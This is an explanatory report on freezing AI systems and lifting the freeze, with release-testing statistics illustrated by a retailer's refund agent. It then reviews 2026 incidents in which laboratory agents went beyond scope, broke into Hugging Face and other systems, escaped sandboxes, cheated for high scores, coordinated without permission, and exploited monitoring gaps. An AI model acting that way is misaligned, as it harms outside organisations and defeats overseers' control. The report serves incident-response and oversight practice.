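When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients and no recorded side effects. The retailer needs about 30,000 sessions without a fault, or three days of normal traffic, to show that the refund agent is back below one fault in 10,000 sessions.

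The table applies the rule to other rates. The last column shows how often an agent would pass if its true rate were one fault in 10,000, the normal rate assumed for the refund agent in the false-alarm calculation.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Normal traffic | Chance that a normal agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 9 minutes | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes | 97% |
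| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 5% |

An agent that has fully recovered will fail the strictest test, in the bottom row, 95% of the time, because a normal agent produces about three faults in 30,000 sessions. A retailer that demands proof of a fault rate below one in 10,000 is therefore asking for a better agent than it had before. It could reasonably rule out a rate of one in 1,000 before the agent pays anyone, then refine the estimate by monitoring the agent in use.

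The length of the test and the number of faults it allows have to be fixed before it starts. If a manager instead restarts the count after each fault and waits for 30,000 clean sessions in a row, the result proves much less than it seems to, because even an agent with exactly one fault in 10,000 sessions would pass by luck after about 19 days on average.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that avoids this restriction. The bound stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. It applies to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next session contains a *kind* of failure nobody has seen yet. The idea comes from estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to a new species. The paper also allows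 a definition that is especially useful after a repair, in which a failure counts as new if the existing safeguards wouldn't deal with it. Under this definition, a fault that the payment software already blocks doesn't delay the release, but a fault introduced by the repair does.

Direct testing is impractical for very rare failures, because measuring a rate near one in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that makes the failure artificially more common, measures the raised rate, and extrapolates back to the real model. On versions of one small model, it estimated rates that low with about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a low-effort scan without labels. The method starts from how safety training changed the probabilities the model gives to each word, so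 a supplier could use it but the retailer probably couldn't.

### Where the bound fails

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also gives two questions to ask whenever a study reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both apply to the retailer, which needs 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000 if its detector catches only half the faulty ones. The detector's 95% catch rate was measured on known faults and may be much lower for a new fault.

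The sessions also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the fault makes many sessions fail, but only on days when the supplier sends the retailer's traffic to a particular group of servers. The 30,000 sessions from three clean days then count as only three observations, and the 95% upper bound on the share of days with the fault is 63%. Two clean weeks would lower it to 19%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem. An agent must pass two steps, and a hidden factor decides whether it succeeds at both or neither. If the factor is favourable one time in ten, each step succeeds 10% of the time. A tester who assumed the steps were independent would put the chance of passing both at 1%, when it is actually 10%.

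Their main result applies to a laboratory that has frozen an agent because it might complete a dangerous task in several steps. Testers start the agent ten times at each of four steps, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that its risk of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent could keep its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. Whether clean tests justify lifting the freeze therefore also depends on what the agent can save between attempts, which the laboratory can control by wiping the agent's working environment.

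Test conditions also differ from use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why tests miss failures: the queries in use may be of a different kind, and there may be vastly more of them. Both would affect the refund agent. After a freeze, it faces a backlog of older requests, many of them duplicates from customers who got tired of waiting, and these duplicates might trigger double payments. It also handles so many sessions that even a failure rate of one in 10,000 means about 365 faulty sessions a year.

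A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. A case with last year's dates and a disconnected payment tool is easy to recognise as a test. Using real requests, with a clerk approving each payment before it is made, gives the model far fewer clues, although a change in its instructions could still reveal the test.

### Returning in stages

Returning the system to service in stages addresses several of these problems, because it gathers evidence from real traffic while limiting the harm a failure can do. Microsoft recommends testing the fix on varied inputs and setting explicit conditions for ending the monitoring period after each stage.

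The refund agent could return in four stages. Logs and monitors come back before any of them.

| Stage | What the agent does | Watch period | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | Handles 200 old cases with payments disconnected | A few hours | The controls stop the replayed incident, and decisions vary no more than usual |
| Proposals | Prepares real cases, and clerks decide | 4,750 sessions, about 11 hours | At most one fault |
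| Small payments | Pays refunds up to $50, and clerks decide the rest | 10,000 sessions, one day | At most three faults |
| All payments | Pays refunds up to $2,000 | 70,000 sessions, one week | At most 12 faults |

One fault in 4,750 sessions is as good evidence as none in 3,000 that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. The longer test is worth the extra four hours because a normal agent passes it 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one. At three minutes a session, the clerks need almost 240 hours to check the longer test, and would need 1,500 hours to check 30,000 sessions.

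The $50 limit makes the risk of the third stage tolerable. If the repair has failed and one session in 20 is faulty, a day of payments under that limit would lose at most $25,000, compared with up to $1 million under the normal limit.

A fault that affects only large orders won't show up in small payments, though. During the third stage, clerks should keep comparing the agent's proposals for large refunds with their own decisions, so that the retailer has some evidence of how the agent handles them before raising the limit.

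The alarm threshold should be lower during the watch periods because a fault is more likely just after a repair than on an ordinary day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the repair has failed in a way that would raise the alarm count. Lowering the threshold from 15 alarms an hour to 12 gives the retailer about a one in five chance of a needless freeze during the final week. But if the count reaches 12, the probability of a real fault is more than a third, far above the 8% at which a freeze is worth its cost.

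### Timers and evidence

US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7%, and reopen when the time is up. A fall of 13% can trigger a second halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and each time trading resumed without anybody having to prove that prices were right.

This works because traders in a panic need a few minutes to read the news, find money and place considered orders. The exchange's computers are not at fault, and a long closure would itself do harm. But if the retailer switched a faulty refund agent back on after 15 minutes, it would go on overpaying at the same rate.

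A timed release therefore fits a freeze whose cause lies outside the system and passes on its own, such as a flood of requests that has overloaded the monitors. If the fault may be in the system, or nobody knows where it is, release should depend on evidence. In a mixed case, such as when payments stopped because a monitor went silent, the executive could approve the release conditions in advance, and two people on the night shift could apply them once the monitor has caught a few test faults.

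Timers can also force a decision. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure should last, and give as examples a workaround that staff must remove within hours, one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. The retailer could require a review every 24 hours at which the executive renews, narrows or lifts the freeze. If nobody decides, the agent stays off and the decision goes to someone more senior. A hospital without an adequate fallback might instead default to restricted use under a pharmacist's supervision.

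### When to retire the system

Some systems never meet the conditions for lifting a freeze. NIST advises decommissioning them but sets no deadline, so an organisation can go on repairing one for months. The retailer could set a limit in its plan, such as 30 days without a version that passes the second stage, or a third freeze for the same fault within a year. Preserving the decommissioned component keeps it available for a court or for engineers who later investigate the fault.

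An agent can stay at the proposal stage instead of being retired or fully released. There it saves clerks about two of the five minutes that a case would otherwise take, and it never handles the money. This may be the best permanent arrangement for a system with an unexplained fault.

### Reviews and rehearsals

Nelson and colleagues recommend ending a recovery with an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. In the Playbook, NIST recommends reviewing the process behind each shutdown as well as its root cause. A timeline is the most useful part of such a review. Suppose the first customer complained at 1:00, the alarm count reached its threshold at 1:40, the engineer ordered a freeze at 1:45, and payments stopped at 2:10. Giving more people the power to freeze would have saved at most five minutes. Better monitoring could have saved up to 40 minutes, and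 a working switch could have saved most of the 25 minutes between the order and the end of payments.

Reviewers should be careful about changing a threshold because of one night's events. People tend to lower it after a costly incident and raise it after a needless freeze, so it tracks the most recent mistake. It is better to correct the estimates used to calculate the threshold. If a freeze cost $60,000 instead of the estimated $40,000, the probability that justifies a freeze rises from 8% to 12%. The retailer could accept the higher threshold or train more clerks to bring the cost back down.

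Candid reporting is harder to arrange. The National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. This protects the company but can keep the report from the engineers who need it. Giving them a separate list of technical changes, without names or legal conclusions, would partly solve this problem. Turri suggests a confidential reporting channel, like those in aviation, for engineers who fear the consequences of describing a failure.

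Exercises test the changes before the next incident. Microsoft recommends at least one a year with a scenario specific to AI, such as an ambiguous root cause or a large volume of harmful output. Google re-creates past incidents for its staff to role-play, a practice it calls the "Wheel of Misfortune", according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. Real incidents are useful for this because they include misleading clues that invented scenarios usually lack.

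Most exercises probably stop when the participants switch the system off. The retailer should also rehearse the release. It could present the executive with 4,000 sessions that include one unexplained overpayment, a queue of 2,400 customers and a call from the sales director, then ask whether the agent may start paying again. The plan doesn't allow this, because the watch period has 750 sessions left. If she releases the agent because she can't reach the colleague who has to agree, the plan needs a deputy for that colleague. If she releases it without trying to reach him, the retailer should change the payment software so that it won't accept the agent's credential again until two people have approved the release.

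## How the 2026 laboratory incidents were handled

In 2026, two AI laboratories, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), discovered that agents had gone beyond their permitted scope and reached other organisations' systems. Both had to stop the agents, and both then froze part of their own work. Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies, which had an interest in looking competent, although OpenAI also admitted mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

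### The warnings before Hugging Face

In the largest case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its August 2026 technical report. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

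OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related incident in July didn't know how significant the May finding was.

On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept working for another week, until the shared service collapsed under the load.

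On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

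*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The June alert was one it failed to act on. A better detector wouldn't have helped much, because the monitor worked and the responders correctly identified the source. But they apparently had no threshold for stopping a run once its agents were using a service in an unauthorised way.

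The July response was better. Its first steps were close to the order recommended for the refund agent, with the evidence saved before the rebuild. The release was the weak step, because OpenAI didn't yet understand why the agents were communicating. It had restored the service and closed the known holes, but the repair hadn't changed how the agents behaved. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, after the rebuild. Even if those attempts were independent, three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

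### Ten days to find every copy

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company seems to have known that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents extended their access inside OpenAI's network, and one solved its assigned test three minutes before the stop began. During a delay that long, the refund agent would handle about 2,300 sessions, and the severe fault from the section on authority would cost the retailer about $460,000.

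On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day about its agents' likely role and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI expanded the freeze in stages. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July it had reports that every workload using the research model's family had shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its first disclosure that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. A day later, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family.

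The response looks improvised. The responders had the authority to stop a run, but OpenAI did not describe company-wide tools for halting evaluations by workload, type of agent or task until afterwards, and those tools were still under development. The checkpoint of 29 July also suggests that OpenAI's records of where its models were running were incomplete. A company needs the inventory of AI systems covered by GOVERN 1.6 to find every copy of a model it has to freeze.

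On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that, immediately after the incident, it had paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. The second pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

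The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, that the purpose of the hold was to assess the models' behaviour, validate safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI restarted the run two days later, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI may well have had that evidence by 28 August. But the condition had no pass mark, and OpenAI both collected the evidence and judged it. The hold was only partly a response to the incident, because OpenAI was also preparing for the stronger hacking skills of its next model, Astra. It therefore falls between an emergency freeze and a policy pause.

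METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. The outside investigation focused on what the models did, so the account of who at OpenAI decided to stop or continue still comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached outside systems. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

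Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, Reuters reports. Anthropic says that in most of its cyber evaluations, the environment has no internet connection and the model is told this in its instructions. If the environment is connected by mistake, a model may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

In a similar case, the testing company Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that a misconfigured test had given models access to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real domain.

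Cases like this one do not fit well within the October definition of a control incident, which requires an "uninstructed" action. The evaluator had told the model to attack a target with that name, and the mistake was in the address. A planner should still treat it as an incident, because the owner of the real domain needs the same help whether the model disobeyed or followed a bad instruction.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a second explanation for its own incidents, that training had made the models too willing to continue into real systems. Its checks before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity", meaning behaviour so far from what Anthropic intended. The two explanations support different freezes. If an open connection was the only fault, Anthropic could stop the evaluations until somebody closed it, but if training was also at fault, it had to examine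 the training too.

Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic briefly paused its own tests of unreleased models and paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nobody has named the people who made these decisions.

By 31 August, external testing had resumed with new safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that most of the training had resumed too. During the pause, the company had built a classifier to monitor the paused environments and modified the classifier so that the model wouldn't have an incentive to evade it. Some high-risk environments were to stay paused until someone reviewed them manually, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

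These are the clearest release conditions in any of the 2026 cases. They apply to particular environments, so a fault in one doesn't hold up the rest. An outsider can at least understand what has to happen, but Anthropic still decides whether the review is thorough enough and the classifier good enough.

### Eighty-four days to tell a government

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed non-public files, but no patient records were found among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The critic in TechRadar used this interval to show how little time a notified victim may have left to save its logs.

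The date of detection is unclear, so the 84 days can't be reliably split between finding the access and reporting it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. If OpenAI found the Medicare access in that review, it probably did so at least a month after the access happened and then gave notice within about seven weeks.

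That would be a partial excuse, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. Either way, the portal's operator spent the whole period unaware that it might need to check its files. No freeze specific to this case is known, and the agent's session had probably been over for weeks by the time anybody could have ordered one.

### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. This barely counts as a release condition, because the only test is OpenAI's own confidence.

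The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had moved training into environments without internet access and tasked teams of its strongest models with breaking out of them. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

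This was much better evidence than OpenAI had on 7 July. In July it repaired the holes it knew about, but in September it also searched for unknown ones before restarting.

OpenAI claimed only that its tests had found no easy way to get online without its monitors detecting it. A difficult route might remain, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. Accepting this risk is reasonable if the monitors are reliable and OpenAI can stop a run quickly.

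On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. It isn't clear whether the monitoring weakness still existed when training restarted. An outside check of the monitors before 1 October would have settled the question.

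In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the restart, OpenAI argued that a laboratory should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and it is unclear whether the company wrote such a document for its own restart.

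By 18 November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it cites its decision to hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of waiting until a model meets its safety standards. Such judgements may go beyond one engineer's opinion, since a safety group inside the company may review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies belong to OpenAI.

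### The intervals compared

The figures in brackets count from the start of the event, except where the table says otherwise.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Medicare portal | OpenAI's September stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June | 20 September |
| Detection by the company | 19 July (8 days) | By 30 July | Unclear | Apparently the same day |
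| First stop | 19 July (5 hours 34 minutes after the alert) | 23 July | None known | Apparently the same day |
| What stopped | One evaluation, then a model family and some training | Cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Nothing specific to this case | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Who decided | Incident responders at first; not named for training | Not named | Not applicable | Not named |
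| Notice to the affected organisation | 20 July (9 days) | Unclear | 10 September (84 days) | Unclear |
| Notice to the public | 21 July | 30 July | September | By 25 September |
| Release | 28 August for the largest training run | In part by 31 August | Not applicable | 1 October (11 days) |
| Published release condition | More evidence of alignment | Manual review or a new classifier, for what stayed paused | Not applicable | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |

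None of these intervals breaches the AI RMF, but they do show which provisions a company can appear to meet without being ready.

MANAGE 2.3 covers responses to previously unknown risks, which in June probably included agents from separate tests working together. If the response hadn't depended on the cause, the on-call staff would have stopped the run first and worked out the implications later. Instead, they worked out what was happening and then left the agents running.

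In terms of MANAGE 2.4, OpenAI could stop an evaluation within hours of deciding to, but needed days to account for all copies of the model. It later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, because those responsibilities had been uncertain.

The monitoring plan in MANAGE 4.1 is supposed to connect detection with response. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but those monitors didn't run on the ExploitGym evaluations. People made the observation in late May, but it still didn't reach the leaders who needed it. A plan that lists monitors but doesn't specify who reads a colleague's report leaves the same gap between detection and response.

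The incidents differed most in communication, which MANAGE 4.3 covers. Hugging Face received notice about a day after OpenAI's alert, while the Australian government waited 12 weeks. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and had evidence to compare with OpenAI's. An organisation that hasn't detected an incident needs notice most, because it depends entirely on the laboratory to learn of it, but it may be the last to be told.

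Outsiders did much of the detection in 2026. They included Hugging Face, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. For the retailer, the outsider would be a bank that notices odd refunds first, so the retailer's plan should give the bank a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

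### Thirty minutes and 35 seconds

OpenAI mainly changed its response by adding a time limit. Its monitors now alert security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

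If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by 13:03. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents made their further gains that afternoon from 14:43 onward. The responders on 27 June knew the activity was real, so the rule would also have changed that day's decision if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It is stricter than the retailer's threshold, under which an 8% chance of a fault across the whole agent justifies a freeze. This seems right for a model with strong hacking skills, since the possible harm is large and mostly falls on other people.

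OpenAI also built a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and on 19 July more than five hours passed before anyone did. The automatic stop is therefore the more important improvement, as long as monitoring detects the escape.

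*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. An organisation that reviews its alerts each morning might not notice an intrusion that short until it was over.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI used what it learned in the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A detector usually does well on the case its designers studied, so the next incident will be a fairer test.

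### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the July incident. The agents cheated to get a high score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI has described similar persistence in another model, which often kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

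The designers of the test could also have given the agents a safe way to stop, but a plan that relies on freezes alone leaves the problem to the responders. OpenAI and Anthropic reached much the same diagnosis. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic has added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks.

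The retailer can use this idea with little effort, because its agent can already pass difficult cases to a clerk. The retailer only has to check that the agent's instructions and targets don't discourage this.

A retailer can't use a handful of laboratory incidents at two companies to estimate how often its refund agent will misbehave. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a later test, using the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The management failures are easier to imagine at a retailer, since any on-call engineer can correctly identify an alert and still decide to leave the system running.

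### How prepared other organisations are

The largest relevant collection of cases outside the laboratories' own reports comes from Manifold Security, which sells AI security. IT Brew's article *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the company's ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

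Manifold benefits commercially from the impression that companies handle incidents badly. Its ledger also can't include incidents that companies are still hiding or haven't found, so the true median is probably longer than the ledger's.

Reported response times also depend on the starting date. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident 10 days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, but 56 days after the agents' first known unauthorised use of the internet in May. A company that reports its own response times should therefore specify which event it counts from.

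In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis covered 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021, and 95% of them involved no attacker. The laboratory cases of 2026 also had no human attacker, but the July incident looked like an attack to Hugging Face, with stolen credentials and copied code, and its security team had to treat it as one. The incident would therefore fall in the 95% if classified by intention, but in the other 5% if classified by what the victim's responders saw. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to what responders will face now, because almost none of the systems in the sample could have acted like the agents in the 2026 cases.

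There seems to be no reliable survey of how many organisations have an AI incident response plan or rehearse one. The Gartner analyst said that many lack even a shared definition of an AI incident, but that is an expert's impression.

A survey that asked only whether an organisation had a plan could also mislead, since OpenAI would have answered yes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, and after July the company added a procedure for misaligned agents to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Better questions would be when the organisation last stopped a running system as a drill, how many minutes that took, and whether the person on call may stop one without approval.
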